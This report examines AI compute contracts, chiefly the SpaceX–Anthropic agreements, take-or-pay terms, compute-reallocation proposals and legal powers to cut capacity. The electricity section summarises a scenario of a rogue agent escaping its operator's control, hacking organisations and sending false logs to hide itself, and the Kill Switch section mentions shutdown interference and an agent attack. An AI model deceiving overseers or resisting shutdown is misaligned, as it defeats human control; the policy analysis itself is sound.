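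These incentives would reverse if SpaceX needed the chips for Grok or another customer offered to pay more. SpaceX would then gain by dropping Anthropic even if Claude were safe, and it could cite a safety concern as a respectable public reason. In both situations, SpaceX's interest doesn't depend on how dangerous Claude is. This is a serious weakness in giving a competitor the power to take back capacity for safety reasons, although a competitor that builds similar models may be better than an ordinary cloud provider at recognising a dangerous one.

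Anthropic has the same right to leave, which limits how much SpaceX can demand. According to an unconfirmed summary of an Anthropic meeting with analysts, which circulated on X on 11 November, the SpaceX deal would not continue past the middle of 2027. The date is plausible, since notice at the first opportunity would end both agreements by the end of June. Musk answered that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. A week later he said Anthropic would probably want another 10 gigawatts, several times what SpaceX had in operation. Neither company has announced such an order, and Infobae found no report that either side had given notice.

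### How a court might read "harm humanity"

If SpaceX reclaimed the capacity during a non-cancellable period, citing Musk's statement, and Anthropic sued, SpaceX would first have to show that the statement described a term of the contract. It would need to find the right in the written agreements or prove that Anthropic had accepted it in some other way. Musk published the statement after the signing date that Cape Fear Advisors gave, and one party cannot normally add a term to a signed contract by announcing it. His later explanations would not help SpaceX, because when he discussed the short lease at the end of May he spoke of scarce computing power.

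If the agreements do contain the words, a court would probably begin with their ordinary meaning, and almost every word is open to argument. "Humanity" could mean the human species as a whole. SpaceX could then act if an AI system helped to start a pandemic, but perhaps not if it broke into a single company's network, which AWS could treat as a security risk. "Humanity" could also mean people in general. SpaceX might then claim the right to act over fraud committed with Claude or jobs lost to it. Musk complained in February about bias in Claude's answers, and a provider with his views might consider such bias a harm to humanity too.

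The phrase "engages in actions" is also a problem because it suggests that the AI must already have done something. The clause might therefore not cover a model that could help people make biological weapons until someone had used it, yet a safety right is most valuable before the harm occurs. A court would also have to decide whether an AI "engages in" an action when a criminal uses it as a tool. Musk's wording does not require the harmful system to run on SpaceX's machines, so SpaceX could try to reclaim Colossus 1 because of something Claude had done in another company's data centre.

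Musk did not say who would decide whether harm had occurred. If the agreements left the decision to SpaceX's discretion, a court might ask only whether SpaceX had used that discretion honestly and in good faith. Otherwise, SpaceX would probably have to prove the harm, and without a definition, a judge might find the phrase too vague to enforce. In either case, Anthropic's lawyers would point to Grok, Musk's old insults and the possibility of a higher price as signs of a pretext. SpaceX could answer that it was giving up its largest customer, but that answer would be much weaker if it already had a new customer for the machines.

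The dispute would also take time, and Anthropic could ask the court for a temporary order to keep the machines running until the case was heard. Taking capacity back by proving harm could therefore be slower than giving 90 days' notice, even though Musk's wording implies that SpaceX could act at once. Once the non-cancellable periods have ended, SpaceX's lawyers would have good reason to recommend giving notice, which requires no explanation. The disputed clause would matter mainly before those periods end, or if the danger were too urgent to wait 90 days.

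### Where the reclaimed chips would go

SpaceX's correspondence with the SEC is the clearest evidence of what would happen to the chips if the agreements ended. SEC rules require a company to file even an ordinary business contract if its business is "substantially dependent" on that contract. On 29 May, SEC staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the Anthropic agreements. SpaceX replied on 1 June that it did not depend on them. It wrote that if they ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed" to other customers because of the shortage, or SpaceX could use it for its own models.

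SpaceX was trying to avoid a filing requirement when it wrote this, so it had a reason to exaggerate how easily it could replace Anthropic. But the shortage makes the claim credible. The analyst Antoine Chkaiban told Roytburg that Musk would not want billions of dollars' worth of GPUs sitting idle, and that electricity is the only large running cost of a data centre that SpaceX has already built. SpaceX would therefore gain from any new tenant that paid more than the cost of the power and the small staff.

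Moving the chips to Grok might be harder than SpaceX suggested. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that SpaceX's engineers ran into communication delays and mismatches between chips when they tried to connect Colossus 1 to the company's other data centres. These problems matter most when a company spreads a single training run across several sites. They would not stop SpaceX from using Colossus 1 on its own for smaller jobs, or from renting it to another developer as a self-contained cluster, as it did with Anthropic. The New York Times reported that Colossus used less than half of its capacity during 2025, before SpaceX began renting it out, so some machines might sit idle for a while if SpaceX could not find a tenant.

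If SpaceX reclaimed 325,000 GPUs from Anthropic and used them for Grok or gave them to another AI company, the world would have as many GPUs available for AI as before. The transfer would make people safer only if the new user were less dangerous than Anthropic, and Musk has not said how SpaceX would check that. If SpaceX reclaimed the GPUs to punish Anthropic for reckless development, it could speed up a company that was no more careful.

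The cut might not stop the dangerous model either. A developer can copy a model's files to another data centre, and Anthropic also rents capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic planned to use the SpaceX capacity mainly to run Claude for subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, and it raised its usage limits for customers when the deal began. If it lost that capacity, Anthropic could lower the limits again and keep running the model that had worried SpaceX. Subscribers would feel the effects first, because Anthropic, not SpaceX, would decide which work to drop.

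Losing so much capacity would still limit how widely Anthropic could offer its models and how much computing power it could spare for training. Reclaiming capacity might therefore slow a dangerous developer, particularly in a shortage, even if it could not stop a particular model. To reduce the total computing power available for AI, however, SpaceX would have to leave the machines switched off and give up as much as $3.1 billion a month in rent. SpaceX's chief executive told employees in August that he could dismiss them for wasting GPUs, so leaving the machines idle would be a striking change of policy.

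## Handing capacity back: what a customer can return, reduce or leave idle

An AI company that decides to slow down can switch off its rented accelerators at any time, but it usually has to keep paying for them. Standard reservations offer small refunds at best. Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft run into the 2030s, and it owes a minimum under each even if it uses less. The SpaceX agreements are unusual because Anthropic can leave them on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

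### Refunds and exchanges on standard reservations

Customers can easily return capacity to the large cloud providers if they have not committed to keep it. A customer that commits to a fixed term, in exchange for a lower price or a guaranteed cluster, has far fewer ways to get out of the commitment. AWS, for example, does not accept cancellations of Reserved Instances or Capacity Blocks.

AWS, Microsoft and Google revise their refund rules often, so a customer should check the current versions. In 2025, AWS let customers return a Savings Plan within seven days of buying it if the calendar month had not ended and the plan committed them to no more than $100 an hour. The earlier example of 1,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each comes to $2,000 an hour, so a plan of that size would not have qualified.

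In 2025, Microsoft refunded Azure reservations only up to a total of $50,000 in any 12 months. If the customer with 1,000 GPUs had wanted to return 400 of them with six months left, the remaining payments on each GPU would have been $8,760, so the cap would have let the customer return five. Microsoft did not refund Azure savings plans, and Google Cloud did not let customers cancel committed-use discounts, which give a lower price in return for a one- or three-year commitment.

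Microsoft also let customers exchange one reservation for another, as AWS does with Convertible Reserved Instances. The new commitment had to be worth at least as much as what remained of the old one. An exchange can therefore move a customer to a different kind of machine but cannot reduce what the customer owes.

These rules suit an ordinary business that reserved a few more machines than it needed. They are almost useless to an AI developer that wants to give up hundreds or thousands of GPUs, so it would have to negotiate the right to return them in its own contract.

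### A right to take fewer chips: SpaceX and Google

SpaceX's agreement with Google, signed on 5 June 2026, lets Google reduce its commitment if SpaceX delivers late. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and related equipment, according to Verdict (2026). SpaceX had to make all the GPUs available by 30 September. If some were still missing a month later, Google could either terminate the agreement immediately or keep the GPUs already delivered and pay a reduced fee.

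Cape Fear Advisors reported that the fee would fall in proportion to the shortfall. The full price is about $8,364 per GPU per month, so if SpaceX delivered only 80,000 GPUs, Google could keep them for about $669 million a month, $251 million less than the full fee. Cape Fear Advisors inferred from the delayed start of full payments that SpaceX had not yet built the capacity when it signed, in which case the clause protected Google from paying for machines that did not exist.

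Only late delivery triggers this right. Suppose SpaceX delivered all 110,000 GPUs on time, and Google later wanted to give up 30,000 of them because it was worried about one of its own models. Under the reported terms, Google could not return those 30,000 and keep the rest. After 31 December 2026, it could end the whole agreement on 90 days' notice, paying SpaceX about $2.76 billion during those 90 days. Google might threaten to leave in order to negotiate a smaller number of GPUs, particularly if SpaceX had another customer waiting for the 30,000.

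The agreement shows that a provider and a large customer can price a partial return. The parties already have a formula for charging Google for 80,000 GPUs instead of 110,000, and the same formula would work if Google asked for the smaller number.

### Anthropic's other suppliers

Anthropic's registration statement describes contracts with several suppliers besides SpaceX. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists the terms from the 26 October version. Anthropic raised the Google figure in its 2 November amendment, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). The table below uses the newer figure.

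| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google TPUs) | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five years for each lease | Only after a default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google commits a material breach and does not remedy it |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a material breach and does not remedy it |
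| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | After an unremedied material breach by Microsoft, or for capacity it has not delivered |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | After an unremedied material breach, or missed targets for delivery or availability |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | After an unremedied material breach or missed delivery milestones; either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda does not lease a building in time |
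| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | Not stated | Only if AMD commits a material breach and does not remedy it |

Apart from the SpaceX agreements, almost every way out of a contract depends on a failure by the supplier. If Anthropic discovered that one of its own models was dangerous, no supplier would have broken its contract, so Anthropic would have no right to return the capacity.

Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a minimum each, regardless of usage. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a September Reuters report carried by CNA, quotes Anthropic telling investors that "if our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference". Mint's *Explained* describes the same arrangement with Amazon. Anthropic would still owe Amazon the full $110 billion if it moved all its work elsewhere.

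However, a minimum spread over many years may leave room for a short pause. The Amazon contract lasts ten years, so the minimum averages $11 billion a year. Suppose Anthropic halved its use for six months, leaving $2.75 billion unspent. If the parties compare spending with the minimum only at the end of the contract, Anthropic could make up the difference later and would waste nothing. If they compare it every year, Anthropic would owe the $2.75 billion for service it had not used. The cost of a pause therefore depends on how often the parties settle any shortfall, as well as on the size of the minimum.

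### Why the published totals differ

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $518 billion to $900.9 billion. They come from different versions of the filing and count different things.

| Total | Version of the filing | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | Confidential draft that Reuters saw in September | Deals with six suppliers |
| $542–567 billion | 26 October | $417 billion in agreements starting in 2026 and 2027, plus $125–150 billion in later capacity |
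| $782–807 billion | 26 October | All the deals that the filing names, including the same later capacity |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Anthropic's own total of its purchase commitments and leases |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | The same total, updated |

The September figure is the sum of six amounts: $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and $20 billion for AMD. Reuters reported that Anthropic could not cancel about 80% of this total or had to pay it regardless of usage. That 80% is the $413.7 billion for Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

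The second total comes from Fortune, as relayed by UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026). The third, Tom's Hardware's own sum, exceeds the September figure by at least $264 billion. About $125 billion of the difference is TPU capacity that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031. The other $139 billion comes from the Nscale and Lambda deals, which were not in the September figure, and from larger amounts for SpaceX, Microsoft and Google.

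The November totals are the best guide because Anthropic calculated them itself. They exclude another $150–175 billion in possible payments under arrangements with no fixed price, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). Those payments are probably for the later TPU capacity and the AMD deal. Even without them, the totals far exceed the roughly $644 billion in named deals with stated amounts. Much of the difference probably comes from contracts that the filing does not describe individually.

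None of these totals is a fixed debt. Infobae reported that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion depended on termination rights or on conditions such as financing, buildings and regulatory approval. The remaining $681.6 billion is about 76% of the total, close to the 80% that Reuters reported in September. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to 30 September 2027 and that much of the remaining spending extends through 2045.

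### Does take-or-pay discourage a pause?

Suppose an AI developer pays $3.1 billion a month for computing capacity under take-or-pay contracts, and uses 40% of it for research that it now considers risky. If it stops that research for two weeks and leaves the chips idle, it still pays roughly $570 million for them, which is 40% of its daily bill of about $102 million over 14 days. Anthropic's operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 was about the same, at $567 million.

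Under take-or-pay, the developer would owe the same rent whether it paused the research or continued. If it paid only for what it used, pausing would save it $570 million. Without that saving, a manager who has to defend the pause to investors can't cite lower costs to offset the lost research.

A pause that reduced revenue or delayed the expansion could also make the remaining capacity more expensive to finance, because the suppliers' financing for the chips is tied to both. Anthropic may issue Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes, a form of debt that can become shares, to cover its lease payments. The interest rate is normally 9% but rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would cost an extra $1.68 billion a year. Amazon has also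 agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing, released in stages as Anthropic meets targets for computing capacity.

Suppliers and lenders would also lose money if Anthropic stopped paying. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* explains that Broadcom and Google have agreed to absorb part of the losses on some deals so that lenders will accept the risk. In a $63 billion deal announced in October, a new company will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic failed to pay, the equipment would be sold, and Broadcom would make up any shortfall if the sale raised less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt. For example, if $10 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $5 billion, Broadcom would pay $2.25 billion and the lenders would lose the other $2.75 billion.

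Broadcom's liability under that deal could reach about $43 billion, so it has a strong interest in Anthropic keeping the equipment. UA.News also quotes an analyst at the ratings agency KBRA who considers TPUs harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's chips, because fewer companies are set up to use them. So a supplier of TPUs would probably resist a return more strongly than SpaceX would.

Take-or-pay discourages a pause in research less when a developer has more customers than it can serve, because it could use the freed chips to run its finished models for them. Anthropic appears to be in this position. It told investors that customer demand had consistently exceeded its available computing power. When demand outran the capacity it had contracted for, it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices than it pays under its long contracts. If it paused some research,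 it could serve those customers with the freed chips and buy less short-term capacity. The saving might exceed the rent on those chips.

The revenue from additional customers could be larger still. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, earning nearly $7 for each dollar spent. The developer in the example would not earn that much on its extra capacity, because it would have to cut prices or find less eager customers. But it would cover the $570 million in rent if it earned only about a seventh as much per dollar.

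Moving the chips would not work in every pause. If the danger came from a model that customers were already using, serving more of them would increase it. Two weeks might also be too short to attract new customers. Moving the chips depends, too, on the present shortage. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and has warned investors that new hardware may arrive before the revenue to support it. In a slump, the developer could neither return its chips nor find anyone to use them, so take-or-pay terms would be a strong reason not to pause.

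While demand for computing capacity exceeds supply, a developer that pauses would probably lose more from the missed research than from paying for idle capacity. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's main plan is to have its models help build their successors, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A right to return capacity would make a long pause cheaper but wouldn't address that fear.

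### Moving capacity instead of returning it

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose slowing AI development by having AI companies keep their chips but devote a smaller share of them to making their models more capable. The companies would publish how they divide their computing power, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the figures.

Each company would begin by logging all its computing jobs in a database. Each entry would record the GPU-hours used, the type of chip and whom the job was for, along with details such as the model, code or data involved. The company would convert GPU-hours on different chips into a common unit, and AI systems and people would then sort the jobs into categories. The company would also estimate how much of its capacity was idle, including spare machines and new equipment not yet in use.

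The most important category is capabilities research, which covers training more capable models, experimenting with algorithms and data, and running existing models to support that work. Dean and Larsen would include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Otherwise a company could continue much of its riskiest research by calling it safety work. They conceded that the category is hard to define precisely.

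In one example, a company that is not slowing down uses 66% of its computing power for capabilities research, including 2% that serves customers but also produces training material. Another 19% only serves customers. When the company slows down, capabilities research falls to 20% and serving customers rises to 51%. A developer that pays $3.1 billion a month in rent and made the same change would move about $1.4 billion of computing power a month away from capabilities research, without reducing its rent.

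Tom's Hardware calculated that Anthropic devoted at least 66% of its spending on computing power to training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. That figure includes safety research and ordinary internal use of Claude, but it still suggests that a company like Anthropic could move a great deal of capacity.

Anthropic could make a change like this without any provider's agreement, and its suppliers and lenders would receive the same payments. The chips would stay with a developer that had decided to slow down. If Anthropic returned them instead, they could go to a company that does not intend to slow down, as SpaceX's plans for reclaimed capacity show.

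But a company could move the chips back to research almost as quickly as it had moved them away, and a report every two weeks would reveal the change only afterwards. Serving more customer demand would also bring in more money for later research, and some of those customers might be building AI too. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers breaking its terms of service. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) says these are likely to include other AI companies that train their models on Claude's answers.

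The proposal also depends on the audit. Dean and Larsen acknowledged that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They were particularly concerned that a company might use computing power outside the database or label capabilities research as something else. They argued that auditors could use additional measures to limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities research might be using 26%, which would still be a large reduction from 66%. However, the 6% is their own estimate, and it applies only with the stronger audit.

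Dean and Larsen wanted companies to face penalties for false figures. They suggested starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish, then moving to financial reports or direct regulation, where false statements would carry more serious liability. This could make a company's board check the figures more carefully, but it would not catch employees who hid work from their managers.

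In a related proposal, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggested that governments first specify when automated AI research becomes severely risky. If a company passed that threshold, governments would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues preferred this to broad measures such as a ban on new data centres, but were unsure whether the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the disadvantages.

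### The pauses of 2026 and Anthropic's earlier promise

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks in August on models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning exercises for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

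It is unclear what either company did with the chips during the pauses. Both pauses covered only some kinds of training, so the companies could have used the capacity for other research or for customers without changing a contract. If they moved it to other capabilities research, the pauses may have made particular experiments safer without slowing development much. A disclosure like the one Dean and Larsen proposed would have shown how the companies used the chips.

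In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause in training if one proved necessary. It also intended to keep its existing models available to its partners during a pause, so money from customers could have helped pay for the idle research capacity.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to improve their models more slowly. Mowshowitz interprets the registration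 statement to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

Anthropic's contracts have become a greater obstacle to a pause since 2023. Its minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion by mid-2026. It then signed about $245 billion in new minimums, a figure that includes leases.

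Anthropic could still afford a pause in the near future. At the end of September 2026 it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, roughly twice what it owes on these commitments over the following year. Infobae's figures imply that the payments will average about $5.8 billion a month until September 2027, then $9.7 billion a month until the end of 2030. At the later rate, $146.6 billion would cover about 15 months of payments if Anthropic had no income from customers and no other expenses, such as salaries.

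## When a government can order capacity cut or redirected

As of late November 2026, the United States had no law written to let officials order a cloud provider to cut off a dangerous AI customer. Officials would have to rely on laws meant for sanctions, chip exports, military supplies or electricity shortages, none of which fits the purpose well. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut a customer down. A federal bill introduced in July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but the order would bind the AI company, not the provider that rents it the machines.

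### Sanctions and other emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis of most US sanctions. Once the president declares a national emergency over a threat largely from abroad, the government can block dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. These orders bind every US cloud provider and can take effect the day the government publishes them. If the Treasury added a foreign AI developer to its sanctions list, a US provider would have to stop serving it at once, even if the contract required notice.

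The government could not easily use the Act against an American company training a dangerous model in Memphis for American users. But courts have read a foreign "interest" in property broadly. In 2002 a federal appeals court let the Treasury freeze the assets of a charity incorporated in Illinois, because the charity raised the money to help people abroad. Officials might argue that an AI developer's foreign investors have an interest in its property, although that would stretch the law much further.

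Presidents have already used these powers in areas close to rented computing. An executive order of January 2021 told the Commerce Department to write rules letting it restrict or ban cloud accounts that foreigners use for cyberattacks. In August 2026 President Trump declared an emergency over foreign-made equipment in the electricity grid. The Energy Department may now set conditions on the continued use of such equipment, according to National Law Review's *White House Issues Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026). This could interrupt a data centre's power supply, but only because of a risk from the equipment, not because of how the data centre's customers use their GPUs.

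The Act releases anyone who obeys a sanctions order from obligations that conflict with it, and protects them from lawsuits if they acted in good faith. This protection is as important as the power to issue the order, because a provider that expected to pay its customer damages might wait for a court ruling before cutting capacity.

### Export licences

The Commerce Department decides who may export advanced chips and can attach conditions to an export licence, such as where the chips may go and who may use them. It can suspend or revoke a licence without notice. These powers work best before the chips leave the country.

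For example, a provider might install 1,000 GPUs in Malaysia under a licence that bars a particular developer from using them, and then rent them to that developer. Commerce could revoke the licence, fine the provider and deny it more chips, but the GPUs would keep running until the provider or the Malaysian authorities turned them off. If the same GPUs were in Memphis and the customer was American, there would be no export licence to revoke.

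Commerce has often used export controls to stop chip sales, which can cause the supplier heavy losses. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, now required a licence. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion, mainly for stock and supplies it could no longer use. Commerce can also change the general rules quickly. In November 2026 it issued another rule on AI chips, according to *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026). This was an interim final rule, which can take effect before an agency has considered public comments.

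### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put national-defence orders ahead of all others. A company that receives one of these "rated" orders generally has to accept it and fill it first, even if that means breaking its other contracts. It has days to accept or reject an ordinary rated order, and may have only hours in an emergency.

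Suppose the Defense Department placed a rated order for 600 of the 1,000 GPUs in the earlier example. If the provider had no others available, it would have to take the 600 from its customer, even if the customer had done nothing wrong. But those GPUs would keep running, because the Department would be renting them.

A rated order requires the provider to serve one buyer first but does not forbid it to serve others, so it is different from an order to switch a customer off. If the provider later found 600 spare GPUs, it could give them to the displaced customer. A government that wanted only to stop the customer would have to rent the machines and leave them idle. At $2 per GPU-hour, idling all 1,000 for half a year would cost it $8.76 million, and the customer could still rent from another company.

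The Act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Under the Commerce Department's rules, an allocation directive can require a company to stop producing something or to divert a facility to another use, which is much closer to a power to shut off computing capacity. In April 2020 the government used the allocation power to keep scarce masks and gloves in the country.

*The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the president must make two findings before using the Defense Production Act (DPA) to control how a material is distributed in the civilian market. The first is that the material is scarce and essential to national defence. The second is that the defence need cannot be met in another way without causing appreciable hardship. The current shortage of accelerators might satisfy the scarcity test, but the government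 would also have to show that national defence needed the chips. Showing that a particular customer should not have them would not be enough.

The government's announced uses of the Act in 2026 were for other industries. The president invoked it in April for energy projects, and later to help arms manufacturers cooperate on munitions, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. A 2024 proposal to apply the Act to AI would have sped up development. Cowan recounts in *The Soldier’s Servant* that a congressional commission on China recommended giving AI the Defense Department's highest priority rating, as part of a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

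The original Defense Production Act let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. A president who tried to take over a GPU cluster today would probably face the same objection.

The priority and allocation powers are also temporary, and they lapsed for several weeks in late 2025. They were due to expire again on 30 September 2026, but Congress extended them in a stopgap spending law that the president signed early that month. The law funds the government until 11 December, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The powers probably run to the same date, because the provisions next to the extension do in the draft from the Senate Appropriations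 Committee (2026).

H.R. 7688, a bill to renew the Act for five years, would also make the Act harder to use against a dangerous AI system, because the president could issue priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April.

A provider that follows an order under the Act is not liable for the resulting breaches of contract, even if a court later finds the order invalid. This protection is among the provisions that do not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The Supreme Court held in 1996 that the protection gives companies only a defence against claims and does not oblige the government to reimburse them.

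### Cutting the electricity

Officials could in theory bypass the contracts by cutting a data centre's power. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do this quickly. The paper ranks cutting power last of six responses to an AI system that has escaped its operator's control, after measures such as revoking the system's passwords, shutting down the model or having the data-centre operator close the facility.

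In Colgan and colleagues' main scenario, a medium-sized company adapts a licensed model for cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations and sends the company false logs, so its staff notice nothing. The original developer controls neither the agent nor the machines, so it cannot shut the agent down. Colgan and colleagues argued that if the companies involved would not act voluntarily, the government's most realistic option would be a court order requiring the data-centre operator to close the facility, although this would take time.

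Cutting the grid connection might not stop the machines. Colgan and colleagues pointed to two recent events in which data centres lost their connection and kept running on backup power. Emergency electricity rules often rely on this ability. In October 2026, a US emergency order allowed an electricity distributor to move large users onto backup power to prevent blackouts, according to Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*. California's SB 886 would force data centres to stop drawing from the grid when supply runs short, according to Canary Media's *Major data center bills advance in California despite industry pushback*. Both measures protect other electricity users, and a data centre with enough fuel could comply without stopping any AI jobs.

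### California's vetoed shutdown duty

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) came closer than any of these laws to regulating rented machines. It covered operators of clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. When a customer used enough of that capacity to train a very large model, the bill required the operator to identify the customer and be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of the resources the customer was using to train or run models.

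Most customers would have fallen below the threshold. A covered model had to use more than 10^26 operations in training and cost over $100 million at market prices. At $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million GPU-hours, or about 5,700 GPUs for a year. The customer with 1,000 GPUs would have spent $17.52 million in a year, so the provider would have had no shutdown duty for that customer.

The bill required operators to have a capability, but it did not say when they had to use it or let an official order them to. The attorney general could have sued an operator that lacked the capability and asked a court for an injunction. A large provider could easily have afforded the fines, which were at most $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, up to $10 million for related violations.

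The bill also would not have overridden a capacity contract or protected an operator from a claim for breach. If it had become law, CoreWeave would have needed the technical means to shut down OpenAI's machines, but its contract would still have barred a shutdown without a binding legal demand. The duty to have those means would have been useful mainly after a court had issued an order, because the operator could then have carried out the order quickly.

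Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, mainly because it selected models by size and cost rather than by the risk of their uses, and CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists the bill as failed. A year later he signed SB 53. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) describes the law as a way to build public trust while encouraging innovation. SB 53 kept a duty on large developers to report serious incidents but dropped the shutdown duty on cluster operators.

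S. 5616, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in December 2024, would have set up a safety office to oversee rented computing infrastructure along with AI models and chips. It expired when that Congress ended.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 U.S. House bill, revives the idea of a shutdown duty but applies it to AI companies. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It would cover any company that offers an AI system to others if the system took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. A lawyer interviewed by TechTarget expected few companies to reach the revenue threshold.

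Each covered company would have to be able to stop its system from answering users, cut off particular accounts and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would also consider requiring companies to be able to limit the computing power they allocate to their systems. After certain serious incidents, the Department could order a company to take any of the actions it is required to be able to take. These incidents include a system interfering with its own shutdown, escaping its operator's control, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage that nobody intended.

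An order would take effect before any appeal. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Department to reconsider, and the Department would have another five days to answer. If the Department missed that deadline, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

The bill has a gap where a capacity cut might be most valuable. The Department could act only after an incident, so it could not stop a training run because the finished model might be dangerous. A developer that never released the model would not be covered. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack Lieu and Moran were responding to, by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July, began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

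The penalties may also be too small. Defying an order could cost a company $20 million a day. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so a company of that size could find it cheaper to pay the fine than to shut everything down. The Department could also ask the attorney general to seek a court order, which would be much more serious to ignore.

An order would also leave the computing capacity unchanged. If the Department ordered Anthropic to shut down a model running on SpaceX's GPUs, Anthropic could use those GPUs for another model, and SpaceX would have no duty to check. If Anthropic refused, the Department would have no express power under the bill to order SpaceX to turn the GPUs off.

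By late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. As Broadband Breakfast describes it, that ban might not prevent a state from reviving SB 1047's duty, because that duty applied to cluster operators.

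### Europe, the United Kingdom and Australia

The EU's AI Act also regulates developers, which it calls "providers". Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

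These powers do not directly cover the rented machines. A developer could withdraw a model from the EU market and keep using the same GPUs in Finland to serve customers in Brazil. Its contract with the cloud provider would continue, and it would still have to pay.

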